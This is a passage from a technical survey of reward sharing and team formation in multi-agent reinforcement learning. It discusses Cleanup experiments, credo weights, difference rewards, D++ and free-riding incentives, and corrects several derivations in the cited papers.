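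Despite the titles of these studies, the agents in the bar experiments also didn't form their own teams. Agogino and Tumer assigned every agent to a fixed team. The companion paper lists letting agents join and leave teams as future work. More than two decades after the first paper, Moslemi and Lee (2025), in *Learning Bilateral Team Formation in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, say that research on teams of learning agents still focuses mainly on predefined teams, one-sided grouping and fixed populations.

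Later research has also studied shared utilities without pooling information. In the model from *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022), all agents can observe the state of the environment, so they learn nothing new about it from being in a team. Any benefit from teams in that model must come from shared rewards.

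## Teams whose members share their local rewards

*Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* began a series of papers by David Radke, Kate Larson, Tim Brecht and Kyle Tilbury, in various combinations, at the University of Waterloo. In these papers, each agent belongs to a team and receives the mean of its team's local rewards. The agents learn independently, without a central critic. The global utility G is the mean reward of the whole population. In several experiments, small teams achieved a higher G than agents that all received G as their reward.

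### How a reward reaches the agent that made it possible

Some actions earn nothing for the agent that takes them but allow another agent to earn a reward. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, call these actions "reward-causing" and illustrate them with an environment of two places, C and R. At each step, an agent stays or moves to the other place. An agent that visits C gets no reward but switches on a signal. An agent that visits R while the signal is on gets a reward of r, which switches the signal off.

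A lone agent does best by going back and forth, which earns r every second step. With several agents, one can stay at C while the others stay at R and collect r at every step.

An agent that receives only its local reward gets nothing for being at C. If it belongs to a team of n agents, it gets at least r/n whenever a teammate is collecting at R. Suppose that each teammate is away from R with probability ζ. The probability that at least one of them is there is

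1 − ζ^(n−1)

which rises with the size of the team. If ζ is one half, it is 50 per cent in a pair and 97 per cent in a team of six.

This explains why an agent at C receives a reward, but not fully why it learns to go there, since it receives a teammate's reward wherever it is. The agent must find that its rewards are higher when it visits C than when it doesn't. In a pair this is fairly easy, because the rewards stop if neither agent visits C. In a team of twenty, some other member will usually have switched the signal on, so a single agent's visit rarely changes its reward.

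Radke and colleagues tested this in a version with two extra places where nothing happens. The agents chose at random 30 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent of their moves took them to the wrong place. A lone agent earned 25.2 per cent of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5 per cent. Larger teams brought diminishing returns. Their members spent too much time at C and too little at R, and their reward estimates for different actions were closer together.

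The lone agent did no better than one that moves at random. A random agent would spend a quarter of its time at R and find the signal on in half of those visits, so it would collect r in one step out of eight, or 25 per cent of the optimum. The lone agent's result is surprising because it used Q-learning, which, like Sarsa, passes the value of later rewards back to earlier moves, so it should in principle have discovered the route between C and R. Its failure may have been due as much to the algorithm's settings as to the lack of a teammate.

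### How a larger team weakens the signal

The same sharing that rewards a useful action also rewards useless ones. To describe when this makes learning impossible, Radke and colleagues adapt a definition from research on single agents. Let Z be the total reward that follows after an agent takes action a in state s. The information that the action carries about Z is

I(s, a) = D_KL( p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s) )

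where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the rewards that follow action a with the rewards that follow the agent's usual mix of actions. If the two distributions are the same, the action carries no information, and the agent cannot learn from its reward whether the action was good.

A game is (ε, μ)-information-sparse if the expected value of I is at most ε under every policy the agents might start with, or if the variance of I across states and actions is at most μ under every such policy. Both ε and μ are small constants that depend on the task.

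The condition on the variance can classify an easy game as sparse. Suppose an agent has two actions, which pay 0 and 1, and tries each half of the time. Both actions carry one bit of information, so the variance is zero and the game counts as sparse. Yet the agent needs to try each action only once to find the better one. Radke and colleagues justify the condition by comparing an environment in which one action pays r with one that spreads r evenly over all actions. They state that the expected information is the same in both, but it falls to zero in the second because all actions there have the same consequences. The condition on the expected value therefore already covers this case.

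They go on to prove that information falls to zero as a team grows. The proof relies on the variance of the team's mean reward, which shrinks as more rewards go into the mean. But the sum of the rewards contains exactly the same information as the mean, and its variance grows. (The proof also gives the variance of the mean as σ²/√n, when it should be σ²/n.)

The conclusion holds for the reason given earlier, that each agent in a larger team accounts for a smaller share of the variation. If the members' contributions are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, one agent's contribution carries

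½ log₂( n / (n − 1) )

bits of information about the team's reward. That is 0.5 bits in a pair, 0.13 in a team of six and 0.007 in a team of 100. The amount never reaches zero in a finite team, so the theorem doesn't rule out that agents in a large team would learn well with enough data.

### Experiments on team size

Radke and colleagues also varied the size of a single team in Cleanup, a game that many researchers use to study cooperation. Half of the map is a river and the other half is an orchard. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning the river. Waste builds up in the river, and no apples grow once it covers 40 per cent of the water. Below that level, more apples grow when the river is cleaner.

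The mean reward was highest in teams of two or four agents, where half the agents cleaned the river and the other half picked apples. In teams of four, the two cleaners worked on different parts of the river. In teams of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them stayed in the same part. Agents in larger teams behaved more randomly.

In a third environment, a large map on which agents gather food and water, a lone agent earned no reward. Teams of two to four did best, as some members collected food and others water. In teams of five or nine, the agents got in each other's way.

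These tests do not isolate the effect of sharing rewards, because the number of agents on the map changed along with the size of the team. Six agents in a fixed orchard may each earn less than four do because there are not enough apples. A lone agent, by contrast, can have too much work. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that waste in the default version of its Cleanup game builds up faster than one agent can remove it, so the researchers adjusted the growth rates to the number of players. Radke and colleagues left the rates unchanged. In the game with food and water, teammates shared their supplies as well as their rewards, so a team member could specialise in gathering one while a lone agent had to gather both.

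Experiments that keep the population fixed and change only how its members share rewards avoid this problem. In *Exploring the Benefits*, six agents played Cleanup as one team, as two teams of three, as three pairs and as individuals. The teams of three and the pairs both earned more than the single team, and the individuals earned very little.

### Credo

An agent need not share everything with its team. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, give each agent a weighted combination of three rewards:

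U_i(z) = ψ r_i(z) + φ U_T(z) + ω G(z)

Here r_i is the agent's local reward, U_T is the mean reward of its team and G is the mean reward of the whole population. The weights ψ, φ and ω add up to 1 and make up the agent's "credo". An agent with ψ = 1 is fully selfish, one with φ = 1 has a pure team utility, and a population in which every agent has ω = 1 plays a team game.

Radke and colleagues tried 21 credos in Cleanup, varying the weights in steps of 0.2. Six agents formed three pairs, and all six had the same credo. They ran each setting with eight random seeds. The table gives the results for four credos and shows how much an apple is worth to an agent, depending on who picks it.

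| Credo | Own apple | Teammate's apple | Outsider's apple | Mean reward | Typical roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 system | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 | 4 clean, 2 pick |
| 0.2 self, 0.8 system | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 | 2 clean, 4 pick |
| 0.2 self, 0.8 team | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 | 2 clean, 4 pick |
| 0.4 self, 0.6 team | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 | fewer than 2 clean full-time |

Giving the agents a little self-interest raised the mean reward by 33 per cent. A pure team utility was also among the five best credos, each of which beat full sharing by at least 30 per cent.

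The results differ because the number of agents that clean differs. Two cleaners are enough to keep four pickers busy. When all six agents received G, four usually cleaned and only two picked, collecting over 700 apples each. With weights of 0.2 self and 0.8 system, four agents picked about 600 each. With weights of 0.4 self and 0.6 team, too few agents cleaned, and the four main pickers collected only a little over 400 each.

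The agents that received G had an incentive to pick, because by these counts every agent's utility would have risen from about 233 to 400 if two of the four cleaners had switched to picking. But a cleaner received only a sixth of a point for each apple, whether it or another agent picked it, and the two pickers already provided a steady reward. A self-interest weight of 0.2 makes an agent's own apple worth two and a half times as much to it as another agent's. In a pair with a pure team utility, an agent receives half a point for its own apple, and apples picked by the four agents outside the pair do not affect its reward.

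Self-interest and smaller teams also reduce the incentive to clean, since most of the benefit of a clean river goes to others. This helped in these runs because the agents that received G cleaned too much. If they had cleaned too little, a weaker incentive could have made the results worse.

The apple counts come from one typical trial per credo, because agents took on different roles from trial to trial. Four agents picking 600 apples each would give a mean of 400, well above the reported 305.5, so some other trials must have gone much worse. Part of the advantage may therefore come from how often the agents found the best division of labour.

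### Who does the cleaning

Radke and colleagues report that the credos with the highest rewards also produced high equality. But they calculated equality from the rewards after sharing, so a population that shares everything scores a perfect 1 even if four agents do all the cleaning. When the six agents were split into three pairs, two pairs each supplied one cleaner, while both members of the third picked apples and relied on the others' cleaning. Two teams of three earned about as much as the three pairs, and their rewards were more equal.

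*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares training methods in Cleanup by the geometric mean of the agents' rewards, which falls sharply if even one agent earns very little. Two methods scored 214 and 70 on this measure, although their total rewards differed by at most a sixth. A designer who cares how evenly rewards are distributed has to include that in G, because a sum or an arithmetic mean doesn't measure it.

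Fewer cleaners can indicate specialisation or free-riding. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), in which language models play a similar game over five trials, separates the two by measuring the total waste each team clears. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B cleared nearly as much waste in later trials and earned at least as much, which suggests specialisation. Teams of GPT-6-Sol and of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, among others, cleared less and earned less. In the credo experiments, reward rose when the number of cleaners dropped from four to two, but fell when it dropped further at 0.4 self and 0.6 team.

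Specialisation is not always best either. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), two agents played a hard version of Cleanup in which a pair with one cleaner and one free rider earned relatively little. Agents trained to value both the other's reward and fairness did better, and both contributed in nine out of ten trials.

### Agents that adjust their own credo

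A designer may not know the best weights in advance. In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) gave each agent a second learning policy that could shift its weights by 0.2 after every 96 episodes. All six agents started with full sharing. By the end, they earned a mean reward of 320, compared with 264 for agents that kept sharing everything. Agents with a fixed, pure team utility did better than both. In the trial Radke and Tilbury describe in detail, three agents cleaned and three picked until one cleaner switched to picking.

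The policy that sets the weights maximises the agent's own reward after sharing, not G. An agent that picks many apples could gain by sharing less of its reward, which would leave the cleaners with less reason to clean. In the trial just described, one picker kept some of its reward, and the cleaner that took up picking did so after its teammate had stopped sharing through the team reward. Two agents kept cleaning, but four trials are too few to show that enough agents always would.

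Part of the original gap between full sharing and pairs may have come from the older software library or from too little training. When Radke and Tilbury used a newer version of the library and trained for twice as long, agents with full sharing earned 264, up from 230.3, and typically settled on three cleaners instead of four. They still did significantly worse than the pairs.

### Cooperation with outsiders

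Radke and colleagues also tested credo in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent meets a randomly chosen counterpart and either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by c and raises the counterpart's by b, where b is larger than c. Defecting changes neither reward. Each act of cooperation therefore raises the population's total reward by b − c.

The 25 agents were in five teams of five, with b = 5 and c = 1, and a counterpart was equally likely to come from any team. Selfish agents soon learned to defect against everyone, and agents that received G learned to cooperate with everyone. Agents with a pure team utility quickly learned to cooperate with their teammates, and almost all also came to cooperate with outsiders, whose rewards they did not share.

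To find out when a team utility makes cooperation worthwhile, Radke and colleagues let v be the probability of meeting a teammate and derive the condition

v ≥ 2c / (b + c)

With b = 5 and c = 1, v would have to be at least 0.33 for the agents to have an incentive to cooperate. Since v was only 0.2, they appeared to cooperate against their incentives.

The formula does not match the reward the agents received. It splits the net gain from helping a teammate between two agents, but charges the whole cost of helping an outsider to one. The actual team reward is the mean over the whole team, which divides both by the same number. Cooperating changes the team's total by b − c if the counterpart is a teammate and by −c if it is an outsider. The expected change is therefore

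v(b − c) − (1 − v)c = vb − c

so cooperation is worthwhile if v ≥ c/b. In this experiment c/b is 0.2, exactly equal to v, so an agent that had to treat everyone alike would be indifferent. The correction also affects the earlier experiments in *Exploring the Benefits*, which had 30 agents. That paper counts 13 of 18 settings in which agents should defect, but by the corrected condition there are nine.

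Both conditions, however, assume that an agent chooses without knowing whether its counterpart is a teammate. In the experiments, agents saw their counterpart's team before choosing. Cooperating with a teammate raises the team's total, because b is larger than c, but cooperating with an outsider lowers it by c, whatever v is. The team utility therefore gave agents no reason to help outsiders. They couldn't earn favours in return either, because a counterpart knew only their team and its own best choice didn't depend on how others treated it.

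Radke and colleagues suggest that the agents cooperated because sharing made their rewards less variable and because meetings with teammates strongly reinforced cooperation. Each agent also used a single neural network for all counterparts, so habits learned with teammates could have carried over to outsiders. In *Exploring the Benefits*, teams of six defected against outsiders when the benefit of receiving help, b, was 2 but cooperated when it was 5. Helping an outsider lowered the team's mean reward by 0.17 in both cases. But each time a teammate received help, the mean rose by 0.33 when b was 2 and by 0.83 when b was 5, and the larger gain would have made the cost of helping outsiders harder to notice.

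Weak credit assignment hurt G in Cleanup, but here it probably helped. A designer can't rely on this benefit, because an agent that learned its team's interests more accurately would stop helping outsiders. The effect also disappeared in some conditions. When agents met teammates only about 3 per cent of the time, a single teammate was enough to produce a lot of cooperation, but agents in teams of 30 earned about what they would have by choosing at random.

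### Is less sharing better?

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, tested in nine games whether agents should generally stop short of full sharing, as the Cleanup results together might suggest. Each agent kept a share s of its local reward and divided the rest equally among the others. The table's columns show how much another agent's reward counted relative to the agent's own, from 0 for selfish agents to 1 for full sharing. On this scale, the credo of 0.2 self and 0.8 system is 0.4.

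| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1260 | 1780 | 1310 | 970 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

The result for Cleanup also holds in this independent version of the game, where sharing at a ratio of 0.5 earned 84 per cent more than full sharing. But full sharing did best in five of the nine games, and in several others the difference was small. In Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when agents give them away, even a modest amount of self-interest cut the return by a third. In Harvest: Open, a patch never regrows once an agent takes its last apple, so all the agents have to limit how much they harvest.

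The explanation may also differ between the two versions of Cleanup. Guo and colleagues' agents cleaned almost as much of the river at the best ratio as with full sharing (scores of 107 and 110). They earned more at the best ratio because they picked more apples, not because full sharing had made them clean too much.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines a game's self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains the best choice, whatever the others do. Suppose that each unit an agent contributes to a common fund becomes k units, which are divided equally among n agents. If agents keep a share s of their rewards, contributing a unit changes the agent's utility by k/n − s, so contributing raises its utility when s is below k/n. Full sharing corresponds to s = 1/n. Agents still gain by contributing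 at any s between 1/n and k/n, and a higher s makes the effect of an agent's own actions easier to see in its utility.

Willis and colleagues estimate this level by training selfish agents and then gradually making them share more. In one of their games with seven agents, the total reward was 295 when agents kept a third of their own reward, and 540 when they kept 29 per cent. Reducing the share they kept to 25 or 22 per cent brought no further improvement, but did little harm.

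The case for sharing less, within the range where the incentives are right, depends on how the agents learn. In Radke and colleagues' experiments, each agent learned independently from its total reward, without a method for working out its own contribution. If such a method gave cleaners and pickers accurate credit, full sharing might do as well as sharing less, or better, since its incentives already match G. Guo and colleagues report that MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central critic, performed strongly in Cleanup but was less stable and did worse than ordinary full sharing in Gift Refinement. Accurate credit is harder to provide in Cleanup than in the bar problem. A cleaner picks no apples, so deleting its actions from the record leaves the apple count unchanged. The designer would have to simulate how the river and the orchard would have developed without that agent.

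Zarov and colleagues point to earlier work on hide-and-seek in which agents divided labour even though they had the same network weights and were trained only on a team reward.

There are also tasks for which the mean of local rewards is the wrong team utility. Jha and colleagues study teams of language models that succeed if at least one member finds the answer. If one of four members does so, the mean of their individual successes is 0.25, even though the team has solved the problem. The mean reaches 1 only if every member finds the answer. Jha and colleagues argue that rewarding the mean leads agents to work on the problem separately and then debate towards a consensus. They therefore reward the best outcome in the team instead.

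### Free-riding in human teams

Economists have a well-known argument that people in teams will work too little. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström considered partners who divide what they jointly produce when nobody can observe how hard each partner works. He proved that no rule that always divides the whole output among the partners can make efficient effort an equilibrium.

Each partner bears the full cost of their own effort but receives only part of what it produces. Suppose six partners share their output equally, and a partner's effort a adds a to the output and costs that partner a²/2. The efficient effort is 1, where a little more effort would cost as much as it produces. But a partner who receives a sixth of the output will stop at an effort of 1/6. The partners' total gain, after subtracting the cost of effort, is then 0.92 instead of 3. Each partner would work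 efficiently only if they received the full value of any extra output, but the six shares would then add up to six times that extra output.

This result depends on a private cost of effort and a fixed sum to divide. A team of learning agents need not have either, since the designer can copy rewards freely and include any cost of acting in G. In Cleanup with full sharing, an agent that cleans gives up apples it could have picked, but all the agents share that loss equally. Dividing the total by six does not change the incentives either. If an agent in such a team does too little, the likely reason is that it has not learned the effect of its actions, or that no single agent can improve the team's total by changing its behaviour alone. Giving the agent a larger share, as one might with a human partner, would help only by making the effect of its actions easier to detect.

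The human problem returns if the designer shares the benefits but leaves the costs private. A language model that paid for its own tokens and received an equal share of the team's success would have a reason to leave the work to others. Jha and colleagues avoid this by charging the whole team for the tokens of all its members. If the team succeeds, its reward is

R = 1 − 0.25 × (tokens used / tokens allowed)

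where both numbers are totals for the team, and if it fails, the reward is zero. A long message that helps a teammate therefore costs its sender no more than it costs anyone else in the team. Failed teams pay nothing for their tokens, because a charge would reward them for giving up early.

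## Which agents should share a utility

Most of the experiments so far put interchangeable agents into teams of equal size, so it hardly mattered which agents were teamed together. In many real systems it does matter, because some agents depend on each other and others never interact. Tasks that no agent can do alone look like the clearest case for a shared utility.

### A site that needs three robots

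Suppose rovers on another planet earn V for observing a site only if at least three of them do so at the same time. The table gives the individual difference utility of each rover at the site, with "absent" as the fixed action.

| Robots at the site | G | Difference utility of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | V | V |
| 4 | V | 0 |

If a second robot joins the first, both still receive zero, so neither learns that it is in the right place. When a third arrives, each robot receives the full V, because the observation would fail if any one of them were missing. If a fourth joins, the observation would succeed without any one of them, so all four receive zero.

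In the beam and message-format examples, acting alone lowered G. Here a robot that goes alone loses nothing, so random exploration can find the solution if success is likely enough. Suppose each of 12 robots picks one of ten sites at random. If a site needs three robots, a robot there has a non-zero difference utility only when exactly two others pick the same site, which happens 21 per cent of the time. If a site needs six, exactly five others must pick it, which happens about once in 400 rounds. Real rovers also have to steer to the site and arrive together, so their chances are much worse.

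A team difference utility doesn't solve this. If the three robots form a team and there are no others, D_T is V when all three are at the site and zero otherwise, which is the same as each robot's individual utility. As with the beam, the robots would benefit from being a team only if they chose jointly.

But sharing a utility doesn't hurt these robots either, although it only added noise in the example with 100 separate contributions. A small formula covers both cases. Let x_1 and x_2 be 1 if agents 1 and 2 act and 0 if they don't, and let

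G = a x_1 + b x_2 + c x_1 x_2

where a and b are what the agents achieve separately and c is the extra value of acting together. Agent 1's individual difference utility is a x_1 + c x_1 x_2. The team difference utility of the pair is G itself, so it differs from agent 1's only by b x_2, which is what the teammate achieves alone. If agents can succeed only together, this term is zero and they can share a utility without any added noise.

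### Imagined partners

Kagan Tumer's group at Oregon State University approached the problem by changing the comparison. A difference utility removes an agent from the record. The method of Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, adds imaginary copies of the agent instead:

D++_i(n) = [G(z with n copies of agent i added) − G(z)] / n

At the site that needs three robots, adding one copy of a lone robot changes nothing, but adding two completes the observation and gives the robot a reward of V/2. If two robots are present, one copy is enough and each robot receives V. Because the reward is divided by the number of copies, n, it is higher when fewer partners are missing.

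Once three robots are there, extra copies add nothing and D++ falls to zero, so the method also needs the ordinary difference utility, D_i. The algorithm in Zerbel and Tumer's *The Power of Suggestion* calculates D_i, and then D++ with the largest number of partners it would consider. If D++ is no higher, the agent receives D_i. Otherwise the algorithm starts again with one partner and adds more until the reward rises, and the agent receives that value. A robot therefore receives V/2 when it is alone at the site and V when two or three robots are there.

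In the 2016 experiments, 12 robots explored 10 sites that each needed three observers, or six in a harder version. Rahmattalabi and colleagues report that robots trained with D++ did better than those trained with the global utility G or with difference utilities, which had more trouble when sites needed more robots.

These "stepping stone" rewards are not fully factored. Suppose three robots are at a site worth 10, one robot is at a site worth 12, and both sites need three. If one of the three moves to the other site, only one partner is missing there, so its reward rises from 10 to 12. But G falls from 10 to zero, because neither site now has enough robots. A designer could use D++ until the robots reliably meet and then switch to difference utilities.

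Zerbel and Tumer describe an alternative, potential-based reward shaping, which adds a bonus for moving to a more promising state:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ estimates how promising a state is, s and s′ are the states before and after the move, and γ is the discount on later rewards. This bonus leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, but the designer must know enough about the task to estimate Φ. In Zerbel and Tumer's own method, a supervisor (such as a human user) chooses the imaginary partners. A robot needs five partners to watch all sides of a hexagonal structure, but only two for a triangular one. The supervisor can offer a robot at the hexagon "null" partners that do nothing, so that its reward is zero and it learns to look elsewhere. Zerbel and Tumer report that teams given such suggestions settled on the desired behaviour more reliably.

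Imagining copies of a robot as its partners, as standard D++ does, is unsuitable if a site needs robots of different types. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer tested 18 rovers of three types on ten sites that each needed particular types, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*. Rovers trained with G or standard D++ failed to learn to coordinate. Imagining partners of random types worked fairly well. Rovers did best when they learned which types of partner tended to produce a reward and imagined those more often, which improved performance by over 40 per cent compared with random types. This method still worked with 15 types of rover.

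The failure of standard D++ is surprising because Rahmattalabi and colleagues had reported good results for teams of mixed robot types, including at sites that needed one robot of each of three types. Copies of a single robot could not complete such a site, so the earlier experiments may have used imaginary partners other than copies.

D++ also requires a formula for G that works for robots that do not exist, and must evaluate it several times for every agent at every step. Dixit, Airiau and Tumer (2020), in *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models*, replaced the formula with a statistical model that estimates G from past rewards and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. A robot receives a bonus for combinations with uncertain estimates, to encourage it to try them. This performed about as well as D++ with the true formula.

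A designer can also make the first successes easier to find. In *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer trained agents while gradually changing the size of the environment and the number of agents a subtask requires. They report that this made learning from rare rewards easier.

### Credit for subsets of several sizes

An agent may work with different partners on different tasks, sometimes at once. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Xie, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse where agent A carries a fridge with B and C while carrying a backpack alone. Each object earns a reward for the whole team. A should receive credit for the fridge as one of three carriers and for the backpack as an individual.

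Their method relies on a central critic that estimates Q, the total reward to expect after a joint action. To credit a subset S of k agents, the algorithm subtracts the average of Q over the actions the members of S might have taken, while everyone else's actions stay fixed:

A_S = Q(z) − E_S[Q(z)]

With k = 1, this is close to the individual difference utility in COMA, an older method that uses the agent's average behaviour as the fixed action. With k equal to the population size, all agents receive the same credit, as in MAPPO.

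Suppose each of three robots goes to the three-robot site half of the time. The table shows the credit a robot gets when it goes.

| Who went | Credit with k = 1 | Credit with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | V/2 | 7V/8 |
| The robot and one other | 0 | −V/8 |
| The robot alone | 0 | −V/8 |

A robot that goes receives V/8 in both columns, averaged over what the other two might do. The size of the subset therefore changes the noise but not, on average, which action the robot learns to prefer. Zhao and Xie prove this for any subset that includes the agent itself. In the table, a robot also receives no positive credit until all three have gone, so this method doesn't replace D++ where the first success is hard to find.

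Zhao and Xie combine three credits for each agent: one for the agent alone, one for the whole population and one for the agents most closely related to it at that moment. They count another agent as related if the critic's attention weight for it, which indicates how strongly the critic links the two agents' observations, is above a threshold. A separate search adjusts the weights of the three credits to get the largest improvement from each update.

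The method, called MACA, was tested in battles from the strategy game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit. In six tasks with a lot of randomness, MACA won 63 to 79 per cent of battles. It beat the best of six other methods by 17 to 21 percentage points with five units per side and by 23 to 35 points with ten.

Credit for related agents mattered most in the larger task examined in detail. Removing it reduced the win rate from 75.8 to 52.5 per cent, while removing individual credit reduced it to 61.9 per cent and removing credit for the whole population reduced it to 65.0 per cent. With credit for related agents alone, the win rate was only 59.2 per cent.

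COMA won at most 7 per cent of battles in any task, even though individual credit is the least noisy option in the robot example. Zhao and Xie cite an earlier explanation, that agents settle on actions that are safe with poorly coordinated partners. Errors in the critic may also contribute, since individual credit depends on comparing actions the agent rarely takes. The robot example has no such errors because it uses the true Q.

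*COSAC* (2026) tests what happens when a reward model ignores how pairs of agents interact. In its game, two agents act in turn and receive +1 if their choices have equal parity and −1 if not, so neither choice is good or bad by itself. A model with a separate term for each agent explained 18 per cent of the variation in new rewards, while one that also had terms for pairs explained 64 per cent. Assigning credit from the separate terms alone gave a regret of 0.144, worse than the 0.104 of a rival method. Including the pair terms reduced regret to 0.084. Treating agents that depend on each other as separate can therefore be worse than not using such a model.

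### Identical and mixed teams

A team can consist of copies of one agent or of agents that have learned separately. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) tested how this affects the choice between individual and team rewards. It used an evolutionary algorithm, which scores many controllers and breeds the next generation from the high scorers.

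Teams of ten simulated robots pushed tokens to one side of an arena. One robot could move a small token, but a large token needed at least two. The robots in a team had either identical or different controllers. The evolutionary algorithm selected either individuals by their own scores or teams by the sum of their members' scores. Selecting individuals resembles rewarding agents separately, while selecting teams resembles using a team utility. Each combination of controller type and selection method had 20 runs of 300 generations, with 100 teams per generation.

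| Task | Tokens | Points for a token | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 6 small | 1 to the robot that delivers it | Mixed teams, individual selection |
| Cooperative | 4 large | 1 to every team member | Identical teams, either selection |
| Altruistic | 6 small, 4 large | As above for each size | Identical teams, either selection |

The level of selection made no significant difference in identical teams, because all members have the same controller and it doesn't matter which of them gets the points. In mixed teams it made a large difference in the individual task, where team selection did worst because a good robot could be in a bad team, and vice versa. A shared utility creates the same noise for a learning agent.

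Mixed teams with individual selection succeeded in that task because they tried 1,000 different controllers per generation, while identical teams tried only 100. When Waibel and colleagues gave both the same number of controllers and evaluations, the difference in performance disappeared.

In the cooperative task, the best identical teams scored up to 70 per cent higher than mixed ones. To test whether poor credit assignment was the cause, Waibel and colleagues again matched the number of controllers and gave 5 points to each of the two robots that moved a large token, instead of 1 point to all ten. Individual selection now beat team selection in mixed teams, but identical teams still outscored mixed teams under either method. They suggest that robots in mixed teams had a harder task because each had to coordinate with nine different partners that changed every generation.

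In the altruistic task, delivering a large token adds 10 to the team's total but only 1 to each robot's own score, while a small token adds 1 to both. A robot judged by its own score therefore gains no more from helping with a large token than from collecting a small one. When robots are evolved, points that all teammates receive also do not help a robot to outcompete them. Mixed teams with individual selection collected mostly small tokens, while the other three combinations collected a higher proportion of large ones.

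In a further test, Waibel and colleagues evolved mixed teams for 300 generations with 5 points for each carrier, then switched to 1 point for everyone. Cooperation collapsed, and the team score fell. A reinforcement learner would probably react less strongly, because it compares its own actions with each other rather than its score with its teammates' scores. It would still undervalue large tokens by a factor of ten.

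These results support giving copies a shared reward and giving agents that learn separately their own rewards. The language-model teams of Jha and colleagues and of Zarov and colleagues are closest to Waibel's identical teams, because one model fills every role. But none of the robots' tasks rewarded specialisation, and Waibel and colleagues did not test teams whose members were similar but not identical. They note that in biology such partial similarity can lead individuals to cooperate even when cooperating puts them at a disadvantage.

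### Foraging and soccer

Tucker Balch had studied specialisation a decade earlier in his doctoral thesis, *Behavioral Diversity in Learning Robot Teams* (1998), which compared a local reward for each robot with a global reward for the whole team. In foraging, robots with the local reward performed better and learned similar behaviour. In soccer, the global reward produced better teams, whose players took on different roles.

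The difference makes sense given who earns the local reward. A forager that brings home an object adds to the total by itself, so its local reward is close to its effect on G. A defender that stops an attack would receive nothing from a local reward for scoring, much like the agents that clean the river in Cleanup. Balch's results suggest sharing a reward when the task needs roles that earn nothing directly.

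*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) adds a third option, difference rewards, to the comparison of local and global rewards. The simulator replays a single step without the water or other suppression that one agent applied, and the agent's reward is the difference this makes. The final burn score, which measures how long the map burned, was 26.6 per cent with a shared reward and 20.9 per cent with difference rewards. Difference rewards also beat a local reward for suppressing nearby fire in all eight pairs of runs with matching random seeds. Where such replays are possible, a designer may not need to choose between Balch's local and global rewards.

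### Learning the groups

Ten agents can form teams in 115,975 ways, so a designer cannot test every grouping. *VAST* (Phan and colleagues, 2021) extends value decomposition by splitting the expected team reward first among sub-teams, which can change over time, and then among their members. With enough agents, VAST did significantly better than splitting the reward directly among all of them. In Radke and Tilbury's 2023 work, the agents learned how much of their reward to share, while team membership stayed fixed.

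The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Multi-Agent Planning* project describes "partial reward decoupling", which tries to break a large problem into separate problems for subsets of agents. If no agent's action affects rewards outside its subset, each subset's summed local rewards agree with G, and agents outside it add no noise to them. Such a division is therefore ideal for both alignment and learning, but few systems can be divided this way.

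If the designer can edit the record of a round, she can measure how much two agents depend on each other:

I_ij = G(z) − G(z_-i) − G(z_-j) + G(z_-ij)

where z_-ij leaves out both agents. For two of the three robots at a site, I_ij = V − 0 − 0 + 0 = V, so they need each other. For two robots that complete different sites, it is zero. If four robots are at a site that needs three, it is −V for any two of them, because either could replace the other.

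Like the difference utility, this measure cannot show that two robots at the site would make good partners for a third, because all four terms are zero when only two are there. Any method that infers groups from past rewards alone will miss partnerships that have never succeeded. The designer has to know about them beforehand or add imaginary partners, as in D++.

Researchers are still working on how to form groups. *HYGMA* (Liu and Li, 2025) uses groups that change during learning, and *Reachability-Certified Subteam Decomposition for Locally Interacting Multi-Agent MDPs* (2026) concerns sub-teams of agents that interact only locally.

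### Where the rules conflict

Grouping agents that affect each other's rewards works for the foragers and for robots that share a site. In Cleanup, this rule would put all six agents in one team, because a clean river helps everyone, yet pairs earned more than the full group. Mutual influence shows how large a team must be for its summed rewards to agree with G, but a smaller team may learn better.

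Grouping copies of the same agent can conflict with grouping agents that need each other. A site that needs one robot of each type calls for a team of different robots, as does a soccer match if defenders and attackers learn separately. The conflict is smaller if one controller can play several roles. Waibel and colleagues point out that robots with identical genes can still behave differently, for example because they start in different conditions or use different parts of the genome. The organisation that Zarov and colleagues trained works similarly.

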